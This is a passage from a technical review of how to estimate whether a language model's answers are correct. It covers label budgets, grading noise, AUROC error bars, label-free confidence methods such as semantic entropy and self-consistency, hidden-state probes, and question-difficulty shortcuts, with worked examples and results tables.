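A larger model can also reduce the number of labels needed. Wu and Wei's formula, fitted to the smaller Qwen2.5 models, predicted that reaching an AUROC of 0.87 would take 14,900 labels with the 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 with the 14-billion-parameter one. When the task is to predict correctness, the model giving the answers is usually fixed, so using a larger model helps only if a separate model judges those answers.

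#### Wrong grades and rare mistakes

Grading errors increase the number of labels needed. If a grader flips a share e of the labels at random, and half the answers are right, the distance between the average for answers labelled right and the average for those labelled wrong shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. A mean-difference probe then needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to estimate the direction equally well, or 1.6 times as many if 10 percent of the labels are wrong and 2.8 times as many if 20 percent are. When 90 percent of the answers are right, flipping 10 percent of the labels means the probe needs about 2.6 times as many. Improving the grader may cost less than buying the extra labels.

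A model that is nearly always right gives few wrong answers to train on. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studied a similar shortage in detecting spam and dishonest replies. It compared balanced training sets with sets that included many more examples of the common class. With only 1 to 10 rare examples, using 1,750 ordinary emails raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045, and using 340 honest replies raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 rare examples, the gain was 0.007 or less. Extra right answers are therefore worth keeping when there are only a few wrong ones, but they help little once there are 50 or more.

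Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam. Doubling the number of examples this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but increasing it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. For correctness, having the target model answer more questions and make its own mistakes is better than having another model write examples.

### More labels or more kinds of question

The variety of the training examples can matter more than their number. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 generated conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instruction. None of the probes predicted whether an answer was right, but the experiment separates the effect of difficulty from that of variety, which the correctness studies do not.

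Checkervarty measured how many examples a probe needed to make half of its total improvement. The median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following. When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, such as answering from a supplied document, all three took 7 to 11 examples. Instruction-following was therefore almost as easy to learn within one kind of conversation, but what the probe learned from one kind helped less with the others.

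Checkervarty suggests a rule for estimating the effect of variety. Train a probe on each kind separately, test it on the other kinds, and call the average AUROC T. With K kinds, a mixed training set needs about R times as many examples as a single kind needs:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

If a probe transfers perfectly, T is 1 and R is 1, so graded answers of one kind are enough for all kinds. If it does no better than guessing on other kinds, T is 0.5 and R equals K, so every kind needs its own full set. For real conversations about following instructions, K was 6 and T was 0.59, so the rule predicts an R of 5.1; the measured value was 4.7. For high-stakes situations, K was 4 and T was 0.87, so the rule predicts 1.8; the measured value was 1.5. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of the 14 test sets with real conversations, which is close enough for planning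 how many answers to grade.

For a correctness estimator, the kinds of graded answer might be defined by subject, answer format or type of mistake. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' results suggest that training on one kind of question helps with some other kinds but not all. Their trivia-trained probes had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on the mathematics problems in GSM8K. Training on more trivia questions did not improve the GSM8K results. Classifiers based on probes trained on GSM8K were about 66 percent accurate on it, compared with 50 percent for those trained on trivia, though some of this gain came from choosing the cut-off on GSM8K too.

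How much labels help depends on the test questions. Ostmeier and colleagues trained a probe on thousands of labels and compared it with a plain average of attention spread, which needs no labels. The probe's AUROC was 0.141 higher when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, but only 0.001 higher on other datasets.

Checkervarty also cites 2024 work by Liu and colleagues, which found that truthfulness probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, and that adding datasets kept improving them. Labeling answers to 100 questions of each of 20 relevant kinds is therefore probably better than labeling answers to 2,000 trivia questions.

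Answers from other models can add useful variety too. Xiao and colleagues trained one adapter on eight models' answers to the same questions, about 80,000 labels in all. Its average AUROC was 0.041 higher than that of eight separate adapters, each trained on one model's answers.

### How large the test set should be

An AUROC measured on a small test set can be far from the true value. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ right and n₀ wrong answers,

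SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ · n₀)

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two random right answers both score above one random wrong answer, and Q₂ estimates the chance that one random right answer scores above two random wrong ones. The formula includes both because each answer appears in many of the pairs that AUROC counts, so the pairs are not independent.

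At an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.6 and Q₂ is 0.643. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers,

SE² = (0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 49 × 0.0804) / 2,500 = 0.00239

so the standard error is 0.049. The table gives the result for other test sets.

| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.049 | 0.65 to 0.85 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.048 | 0.66 to 0.84 |
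| 900 | 100 | 0.022 | 0.71 to 0.79 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.015 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

A test set with 180 right and 20 wrong answers is hardly more informative than one with 50 of each. With only 20 wrong answers, the standard error can't fall below 0.043 however many right answers are added.

Small test sets are common in recent work. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) uses about 1,000 answers from each benchmark and keeps a fifth, about 200, for testing. With a test set that size, the standard error at an AUROC of 0.75 is at least 0.034, so a difference of 0.02 between two probes on one benchmark is weak evidence that one is better.

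Comparing two methods on the same answers is somewhat easier, because an unusually hard set of answers tends to lower both scores. If r is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates and their standard errors are equal,

SE of the difference = SE · √(2(1 − r))

When r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference equals that of a single AUROC. The observed gap then has to be about 0.10 to be statistically significant with 50 answers of each class, and about 0.03 with 500. An observed gap of 0.02 needs about 1,100 of each, and even then a true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time.

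In practice, researchers don't need to know r, because they can resample the test questions a few thousand times, as Kirin did, and recompute the difference between the methods each time.

Small test sets also make calibration look worse than it is. Suppose an estimator is perfectly calibrated, all its estimates are close to 0.7, and the test sorts them into ten bins with the same number of answers in each. With 200 answers, each bin holds 20, and chance alone gives an average ECE of about 0.08. That average falls to about 0.04 with 1,000 answers and about 0.01 with 10,000. An ECE of 0.05 on 200 answers is therefore no evidence of poor calibration.

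### Deciding when to stop labelling

Before collecting training labels, developers should set aside two groups of questions from the intended use and grade the target model's answers to both. One group is for drawing the learning curve, and the other is for the final test. Testing on a group that has already guided decisions about training will make the finished estimator look slightly better than it is.

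The next step is to train on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 labels, drawing several random subsets at the smaller sizes and retuning the penalty each time, and plot the AUROC and Brier score on the held-out questions. Checkervarty defines a curve as flat when no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to AUROC. Even with eight random draws at each size, the measured gains had standard errors of 0.005 to 0.01, so the stopping point could be off by one step.

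A fitted curve gives a rough forecast of what more labels would add. For a single model, Wu and Wei's formula reduces to

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) · D₀ / (D + D₀)

where D₀ is the number of labels at which the error is halfway between 0.5 and its floor. Suppose the AUROC is 0.65 with 500 labels, 0.70 with 1,000 and 0.74 with 2,000. A floor of 0.2 and a D₀ of 500 fit these results exactly. The formula then predicts 0.767 with 4,000 labels, 0.782 with 8,000 and 0.791 with 16,000. By Checkervarty's standard, labelling should stop at 8,000, though an expensive grader may make 4,000 the sensible limit. Three noisy measurements don't determine the curve well, so it should be fitted again after each batch.

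A flat curve only means that more questions of the same kind won't help. Before stopping, it is worth collecting two more batches at equal cost, one from the existing sources and one from kinds of question missing from the training set. The estimator's mistakes on the first held-out group can suggest which kinds to add. The next step is to train one estimator on the old data plus each batch, and compare the two on that same group by resampling its questions. If the more varied batch helps more, the remaining budget should go to more varied questions. If neither batch helps, cleaner grades, a different layer or token, or an adapter in place of a probe may help more than further labels.

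## Comparison with methods that need no labels

Several methods estimate confidence without training on graded answers. Some use probabilities the target model has already computed, while others ask it a further question or have it answer several times. Developers still need graded answers to test these methods, but a few hundred may be enough. Collecting thousands more to train an estimator is worthwhile only if the estimator clearly beats the best of these methods on the same answers.

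### How the methods work and what they cost

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's tokens were, on average, for the model that wrote it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(s_t | x, s₁, …, s_t₋₁)), summed over the T tokens

Lower perplexity means higher confidence. Perplexity takes almost no extra compute, because the model already computes the token probabilities while writing. But because it averages over all tokens, it can obscure a low probability on the one that matters. For example, if nine tokens of a ten-token answer have probability 0.95 and the tenth, the name that the question asks for, has 0.3, the perplexity is 1.18, the same as if every token had probability 0.85.

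*TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tracks where the uncertainty occurs. Its score combines the uncertainty at early tokens, the highest uncertainty in any run of four tokens, and the improbability of the whole answer. Among answers with low average risk, 22 percent were wrong when the risk was evenly spread and 55 percent when it had a sharp peak. The method uses only numbers from the original generation, so it takes little more computation than perplexity.

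P(True) takes one more step, which is to ask the model whether its answer is true. In the usual version, the model processes the question and the whole answer again. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) instead added the true-or-false question after the original response, so the model could reuse its stored results. On mathematics problems, this cut the number of tokens to process by 88 percent, and calibration was about as good as in the usual version.

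Asking a model to state its confidence takes only a prompt and a few extra tokens, and it works even when a commercial interface returns only text. Kapoor and colleagues asked for a probability between 0 and 1 with no explanation, and recorded 0.5 when a program could not read the reply. The main difficulty is that models not trained for this task tend to state high confidence for nearly everything, as Cacioli found.

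Self-consistency has the model answer the same question several more times and estimates the chance that the original answer is right as the share of new answers that agree with it. Ten samples require generating about ten times as much text as the original answer, plus ten comparisons with the original. If the answers are single letters or numbers, a program can compare them directly. Otherwise, another language model usually compares them.

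#### A semantic entropy example

Semantic entropy also starts from repeated answers, but it measures how widely they are spread over different meanings. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then computes

semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) · log p(g), summed over the groups g

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. The original version weights answers by their probabilities, but simple counts work when an interface does not provide those.

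Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Four replies are "Canberra", three are "It's Canberra", two are "Sydney" and one is "Melbourne". The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.80

Without grouping, the two ways of saying Canberra would count as different answers and the entropy would be 1.28. The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when they all have different meanings.

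If all three wrong replies were "Sydney", self-consistency for Canberra would still be 0.7, but semantic entropy would fall to 0.61. Self-consistency scores each answer separately (0.7 for Canberra and 0.2 for Sydney with the original replies), while semantic entropy gives one number for the question, whichever answer the user sees. Neither measure can detect an error the model makes consistently. If the model answers "Sydney" ten times, self-consistency is 1 and semantic entropy is 0.

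Grouping the answers takes additional computation. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and checking whether each answer in a pair implies the other takes up to 90 comparisons. A program can skip some of these by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group.

#### Probes trained without grades

Jannik Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid repeated sampling when the system is in use. Training them requires no graded answers. A program samples several answers to each training question and computes their semantic entropy, and the probe is trained to predict from a hidden state whether that entropy is high or low. The probe then needs only one hidden state for each new question. Because it learns to predict how much the model's answers vary, it learns to treat a wrong answer that the model gives consistently as a confident one.

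Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a truth direction without using grades or samples. For each question, a program writes two versions of the text, one saying that an answer is right and the other that it is wrong. It saves the model's hidden state for each version and subtracts the average state for all texts of that kind, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "right" or "wrong". It then trains a linear probe, with outputs p⁺ and p⁻ for the two versions, to minimise

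loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, since exactly one version should be true. The second term stops the probe from giving both 0.5. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01.

Outputs of 0.1 and 0.9 also have a loss of 0.01, so the training does not determine which end of the direction means "true". A few graded answers can show which end it is. A more serious problem is that other properties can satisfy the same loss. For example, if one version of a statement matches popular opinion, the other does not, so the probe may find popularity instead of truth. Burns and colleagues reported that, on models now superseded, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' ordinary answers.

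| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each answer | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | None | Almost none | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | None | Pass over the added question, or over the whole text | Token probabilities |
| Confidence stated in words | None | A few tokens to write | Text |
| Self-consistency, 10 samples | None | 10 more answers, 10 comparisons | Text |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | None | 10 more answers, up to 90 comparisons | Text |
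| Semantic entropy probe | Repeated answers to the training questions | A few thousand operations | Hidden states |
| Contrast-consistent search | Two passes for each training question | Two passes | Hidden states |

### Two tests of sampling with different results

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that trained estimators clearly outperformed both sampling and confidence stated in words on MMLU questions without answer options. Sampling was well calibrated but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained estimators, but it was poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling on held-out graded answers. Prompting even the strongest of the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models tested gave a lower AUROC than fine-tuning Llama 2 7B to judge its own answers.

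In 2026, Wang and colleagues found almost no gap between self-consistency and LoRA adapters on short trivia answers. They tested versions of three base models saved during training. The table gives AUROC for self-consistency and two adapters, one trained on the same versions used in the test and the other only on earlier versions.

| Model and test | Self-consistency | Adapter, same versions | Adapter, earlier versions |
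|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| Marin 8B, TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.901 | 0.834 |
| Olmo 3 32B, TriviaQA | 0.903 | 0.898 | 0.860 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Jeopardy | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.871 |
| Marin 8B, Jeopardy | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.834 |
| Olmo 3 32B, Jeopardy | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.860 |

In all six tests, self-consistency came within 0.015 of the better adapter and beat the adapter trained on earlier model versions, even though the adapters were trained on 5,000 questions from the same dataset as the test. The adapter trained on the model versions it was tested on slightly outperformed self-consistency in five of the six tests, and its lead was larger on questions that one version of a model answered correctly and another did not.

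Sampling quality probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. Kapoor and colleagues drew ten random answers and chose the sampling settings arbitrarily, because searching for better ones would have taken too much computation. Scores based on ten random samples are noisy. Suppose a model would give one answer to a question 60 percent of the time, and one answer to a second question 80 percent of the time. With ten samples each, the first answer would score higher about 10 percent of the time, and the two would tie another 12 percent.

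Wang and colleagues avoided this noise with beam search. At each step, the program extends its partial answers and keeps the ten most probable. It then groups the finished answers by meaning and adds up the exact probabilities in each group. This works well for an answer of a few words, because ten candidates can cover most of the probability, but they would cover very little of it for an answer as long as a paragraph.

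Wang and colleagues also helped self-consistency by taking the most probable group as the model's answer, whereas Kapoor and colleagues kept the greedy answer, which may not belong to the largest group. The models differ too. The answer probabilities of base models are often well calibrated, but half of the 2024 models had further training as assistants. No experiment has changed these factors one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Still, the 2024 result is weak evidence against sampling on short answers, because a much better version of sampling was possible.

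### Other comparisons

Xu and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The table gives averages over four sets of questions: multilingual reading, school arithmetic, trivia, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Every method scored the same answers, and none in the table sampled additional ones. Xu and colleagues computed the Brier scores after calibration on held-out graded answers.

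| Method | Trained on grades | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated in words | No | 0.697 | 0.183 |
| P(True) | No | 0.715 | 0.178 |
| Probability of the answer, adjusted for length | No | 0.719 | 0.178 |
| Probability of the whole answer | No | 0.758 | 0.149 |
| Probe on hidden states | Yes | 0.766 | 0.159 |
| TRACE | No | 0.772 | 0.154 |
| TRACE+ | Yes | 0.792 | 0.137 |

TRACE+ is a logistic regression on token-level uncertainty and answer length. It did better than the probe, so the labels were useful even without hidden states. A probe at the exact answer token might have done better, given Orgad and colleagues' results. The probe and TRACE differ by only 0.006, which is too small to show that either is better.

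Dividing by length made the answer's probability a worse predictor, mostly because of the multilingual questions, where AUROC fell from 0.812 to 0.694. Long answers to those questions may have contained more mistakes, or the grader may have marked them wrong more often. Either way, the probability is worth testing with and without the adjustment.

Xu and colleagues also measured how concentrated the probability was among several beams. The best of these measures reached 0.887 on school arithmetic, ahead of TRACE+ at 0.864, but only 0.738 on TriviaQA. Wang and colleagues grouped their beams by meaning and scored far higher on TriviaQA. The two studies used different models, so grouping may not explain the whole gap, but it should matter most when an answer can be phrased in several ways.

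A small informal test had a similar result. *Do Language Models know what they know?*, an undated post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes a LoRA adapter for phi4-instruct. The team sampled three answers to each question and kept only those on which three automatic graders agreed. Trained on about 20,000 examples, the adapter worked on a dataset left out of training, but it did not do substantially better than the baselines. The team calls the results preliminary, and they cover one model, so they show only that 20,000 labels don't guarantee a large improvement.

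AUROC does not measure whether a method's probabilities are accurate. Ma and colleagues measured this on school mathematics. The table gives ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where the model got 82 percent of answers right, and on GSMHard, a version with larger numbers, where it got 35 percent right.

| Score | GSM8K | GSMHard |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, whole response | 0.053 | 0.457 |
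| Average token probability, final answer only | 0.166 | 0.622 |
| P(True) | 0.097 | 0.333 |

The error of 0.053 on GSM8K is low partly by luck, because average token probability stays high on both sets and is close to the model's accuracy on the easier one. On GSMHard, accuracy falls by 47 points but the scores barely change. Calibration on graded answers cut the error of the final-answer score from 0.622 to 0.064, and 50 graded answers were enough for a large improvement. A method that can rank answers without labels may therefore still need a few labels to give usable probabilities.

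### Whether hidden states add anything

A probe can score well by detecting something that the output already reveals. For instance, it might use the hidden state to detect that the model gave its answer a low probability, when a program could have used that probability directly. The fair test is to build the best possible estimator from outputs, add the hidden states, and measure the improvement.

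Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, ran this test on two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-recall task, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to supply its catalogue number. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions. Their baseline combined five blocks of information:

- the answer itself, such as the letter or catalogue number;
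- its length and format;
- its full text, or the text of the chosen option;
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers, with stated confidence as well in the open-recall task;
- the text of the prompt.

They trained a logistic regression on each block and another to combine the five scores. They then added the score of a probe on the hidden states as a sixth input. The other five scores stayed the same, so any improvement came from the hidden states. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the improvement as a share of the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

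| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |

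The abstract gives gains of about 0.004 and 0.039, which are not averages of these results. The first matches Llama's gain of 0.0040 on open recall and the 0.0043 gain from a variant for Qwen. The second comes from a version of the multiple-choice test in which the baseline also included Llama's full response. Llama usually explained its choice, which improved the baseline and reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen usually gave only a letter, so its gain hardly changed.

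The tiny gains on open recall are weak evidence about factual questions in general. A response counted as wrong only if it contained a catalogue number that did not exist, so a real number for the wrong technique counted as right. The same invented numbers could also appear in both the training and test sets. For Qwen, an estimator that used only the catalogue numbers reached 0.983, probably in part by learning which ones were fake, which left almost no room for the hidden states to improve the score.

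The multiple-choice results are more informative. There the probe alone beat all five blocks together, and adding it to the blocks improved results further. Li, Ma and Wang fixed the probe's layer in advance at 70 percent of the model's depth, rather than choosing the layer that worked best. For Qwen, replacing the logistic regression probe with a neural network reduced the gain from 0.029 to 0.005.

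The baseline itself learned from about 1,750 graded answers for multiple choice and more than 8,600 for open recall. The study therefore shows how much hidden states help when labels are already available, not that label-free methods are as good as trained ones. If a commercial interface does not expose hidden states, a trained estimator that uses only prompts and outputs may lose little AUROC on some tasks and several points on others.

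*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) also finds that probes and outputs share much of their information. Controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3 percent of the probes' signal across 14 models, and methods that used only the output could not recover the rest. How much remained depended on the model's architecture and training, so a gain measured on one model may not hold for another.

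In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from prompt features. Among obscure questions, it was 2.5 points worse. Both differences were within the noise. The paper points out that a model's decision to refuse a question must be encoded in its hidden states, because the model makes that decision, but whether an answer is correct depends on the outside world, and the model need not represent it.

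### A large gain over a weak baseline

A gain can look large because the baseline is weak. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) reported that 50 graded questions were enough to find a direction that chose answers much better than the model's own probabilities did. They computed a mean-difference direction from the right and wrong options for each question, then chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest along it.

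Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this raised accuracy by up to 32 percentage points on science and general-knowledge questions and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On one set of science questions, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 48 to 80 percent.

The baseline gave the model only the question and chose the option whose text had the highest average log-probability. This has the same problems as sentence probability, since a common phrase can score higher than a correct but unusual one. A fairer baseline would show the model all the options with letters and compare the letters' probabilities, which also needs no graded answers. The paper's main comparisons do not include this baseline, so the large gains do not show that hidden states hold more information than the output.

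The advantage also disappeared on free-text answers. When Armstrong and colleagues used the direction to choose among five answers to each trivia question, accuracy was 35.3 percent, compared with 36.0 percent for the greedy answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7 percent. They attributed the result to the change in format, since they had found the direction using short supplied answers and the model wrote longer ones.

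Armstrong and colleagues mainly tested whether a direction could replace the model's output in choosing an answer. Li, Ma and Wang instead used their multiple-choice test to see whether hidden states could help predict if the model's chosen answer was wrong. A signal that is worse than the output on its own can still improve an estimator that uses both.

### When labels are worth buying

Labels are most useful when a model repeats the same wrong answer. Self-consistency, semantic entropy and semantic entropy probes all rate such an answer as reliable. An estimator trained on graded answers can learn that certain kinds of confident answer are often wrong, but only if its training set includes enough of them. Developers can check for repeated errors by sampling ten answers to each question in a graded test set and counting how many of the wrong answers have high agreement.

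Labels can also pay for themselves by replacing repeated sampling. If the two methods are equally accurate, the number of questions needed to recover the cost is

break-even = (number of labels × cost per label + training cost) / saving per question

Suppose generating an answer costs 1 unit of money and having a judge model grade it costs 2. Then 5,000 labeled answers cost 15,000 units. A probe that replaces ten extra samples per question saves about 10 units per question, so the savings cover the cost of the labels after 1,500 questions. If an expert grades each answer for 500 units instead, this takes about 250,000 questions. A probe saves little or no computing compared with perplexity or P(True), so better predictions have to justify the cost of the labels.

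Training on labelled answers is most likely to improve predictions of correctness when users' questions resemble the training questions. Ostmeier and colleagues, for example, found that labels helped on questions from the same dataset but hardly at all on others. Labelling is therefore more worthwhile for a stable product that receives one kind of question than for a general assistant whose users may ask anything.

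If a label-free score already ranks answers well but its probabilities are wrong, a small calibration set is enough to correct them. On short factual answers, self-consistency with grouping may leave too little room for improvement to justify collecting thousands of labels, unless sampling is too slow or expensive. It is harder to decide whether two long answers agree, so results on trivia are a poor guide to performance on long answers.

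Before buying a large training set, developers can run the label-free methods on the graded test questions they need anyway. They can then collect about 1,000 training labels and fit two logistic regressions, one on the label-free scores alone and one that also includes a probe's score. To keep the comparison fair, the probe's scores on the training answers should come from cross-validation, as in Li, Ma and Wang's study. If the first regression barely improves on the best single score, and adding the probe doesn't help either, more labels of the same kind are unlikely to be worth buying.

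## Separating a judgement of the answer from the difficulty of the question

Models get some kinds of question right far more often than others, so an estimator can beat every label-free method just by recognising the kind of question, without judging the answer.

Suppose half of a test set is geography, where the model is right 90 percent of the time, and half is chemistry, where it is right 30 percent of the time. One estimator outputs 0.9 for every geography answer and 0.3 for every chemistry answer. Geography supplies 75 percent of all the right answers (0.45/0.60), and chemistry supplies 87.5 percent of the wrong ones (0.35/0.40). Therefore

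AUROC = 0.75 × 0.875 + ½ × (0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.875) = 0.81

The first term covers pairs with a right geography answer and a wrong chemistry answer, which the estimator ranks correctly. The second covers pairs from the same topic, which it scores equally. The estimator is also perfectly calibrated, but it gives any two answers to the same question the same score.

A second estimator ignores the topic but scores a right answer above a wrong one 80 percent of the time. The last row of the table shows the best combination of the two estimators, assuming the second one's scores are normally distributed.

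| Estimator uses | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Answer only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.80 |

A good estimator should use the difficulty of the question. But the ordinary AUROC hardly distinguishes the first two estimators, because almost all of its pairs come from different questions. In a test set with equal numbers of answers to each of 1,000 questions, at most one pair in 1,000 comes from the same question.

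### How well the question alone predicts success

With greedy decoding, the question determines the answer, so an estimator that sees only the question could in principle reach an AUROC of 1. With sampling, the model can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next, which limits the estimator's AUROC. If the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, an estimator that outputs each question's exact success rate has an AUROC of 0.83.

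In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK), the best-known estimator of this kind. They added a value head, an extra output that turns the hidden state at the last token into a probability, and fine-tuned it together with the whole model. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers. The training set contained one copy of the question per answer, labelled "I know" if the answer was right and "I don't know" if it was wrong, so the head learned to output the share of right answers.

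The 52-billion-parameter version had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. For this figure, a question counts as known if more than half of its sampled answers are right. This removes most of the luck of sampling, so the figure is not comparable with an AUROC for single answers. The version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.624 on GSM8K, and training on arithmetic, programming and story completion as well raised this to 0.752.

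P(IK) depends on more than the average accuracy for a topic. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model had a P(IK) of 18 percent. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised P(IK) to 78 percent. However, a model can have a high success rate without knowing the answer. If it picks a number at random when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, it will be right about three times in four.

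#### General difficulty and one model's difficulty

A question can be hard for everyone or hard for one model in particular. To separate these cases, Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training data. They then looked at the trivia questions that only one model answered correctly.

| Average P(IK) | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
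|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model had a higher P(IK) on its own successes, but only by 5 to 7 points. P(IK) therefore contains some information about the particular model. The gap might be larger on other questions, since many of these were probably borderline for both models.

Later results also suggest that general difficulty is easier to detect than a model's own chance of success. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt predicted difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this gap may come from noisy labels, since the team estimated some success rates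 from only five answers per problem.

#### Question-only probes on new kinds of question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tested their trivia-trained probes on other kinds of question, alongside the classifiers trained on embeddings (numerical summaries) of the question text. The table gives AUROC for Mistral 7B.

| Test questions | Text embedding | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.846 | 0.796 |
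| Birth years of notable people | 0.673 | 0.760 |
| Countries of cities | 0.710 | 0.880 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.493 | 0.782 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.638 | 0.645 |
| GSM8K | 0.559 | 0.579 |

The embedding classifier did better on trivia, but the probe usually did better elsewhere. This suggests that the hidden state contains information about which questions the model itself can answer, while the embedding classifier learned which trivia subjects were hard. The probe failed on GSM8K's multi-step word problems but worked on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?"

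The probe's mistakes show the limits of an estimate based only on the question. One of its highest scores for a wrong answer was on A. A. Milne's birth year, which Mistral gave as 1892 instead of 1882. A high score is reasonable because Milne is famous, but it does not indicate whether this particular year is wrong.

#### Predicting whether code will work

Question-only probes can score highly on programming too. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 444 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model's first program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone.

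Di Cicco also removed the effect of length from the hidden states by fitting a straight line to predict each of the state's 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracting the prediction. The AUROC fell only to 0.842, so length explains little of the result.

Prompt length is a weak measure of difficulty, though. On LiveCodeBench tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that prompt length gave AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.64 for six other models and settings, while a classifier based on the words in the task reached up to 0.86. Di Cicco did not test such a classifier or control for the benchmark's easy, medium and hard ratings. The study also capped programs at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly have predicted which tasks needed longer programs. The result shows that success can be predicted from the prompt, but not that the model has assessed its own solution, which it had not yet written.

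### Measuring what the question text gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, directly measured how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly. They gave only the question to a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too small to hold most of the facts involved. A classifier on the encoder's output predicted whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

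They identify several reasons:

- Subject: on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, Llama got nearly everything right in some subjects and nearly everything wrong in others.
- Format: a question with two options gives a guesser a 50 percent chance, while an open question gives almost none.
- Incomplete references: Daniel Bernoulli worked in several fields, but the reference answer lists only physics. Where such gaps are common, a classifier can learn that a certain type of question tends to get the label "wrong".

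The table shows what happened when they removed two of these shortcuts. The probe reads Llama's hidden state before the answer.

| Test | Question encoder | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, subjects also in training | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA, all questions | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| HotpotQA, without two-option questions | 0.55 | 0.73 |

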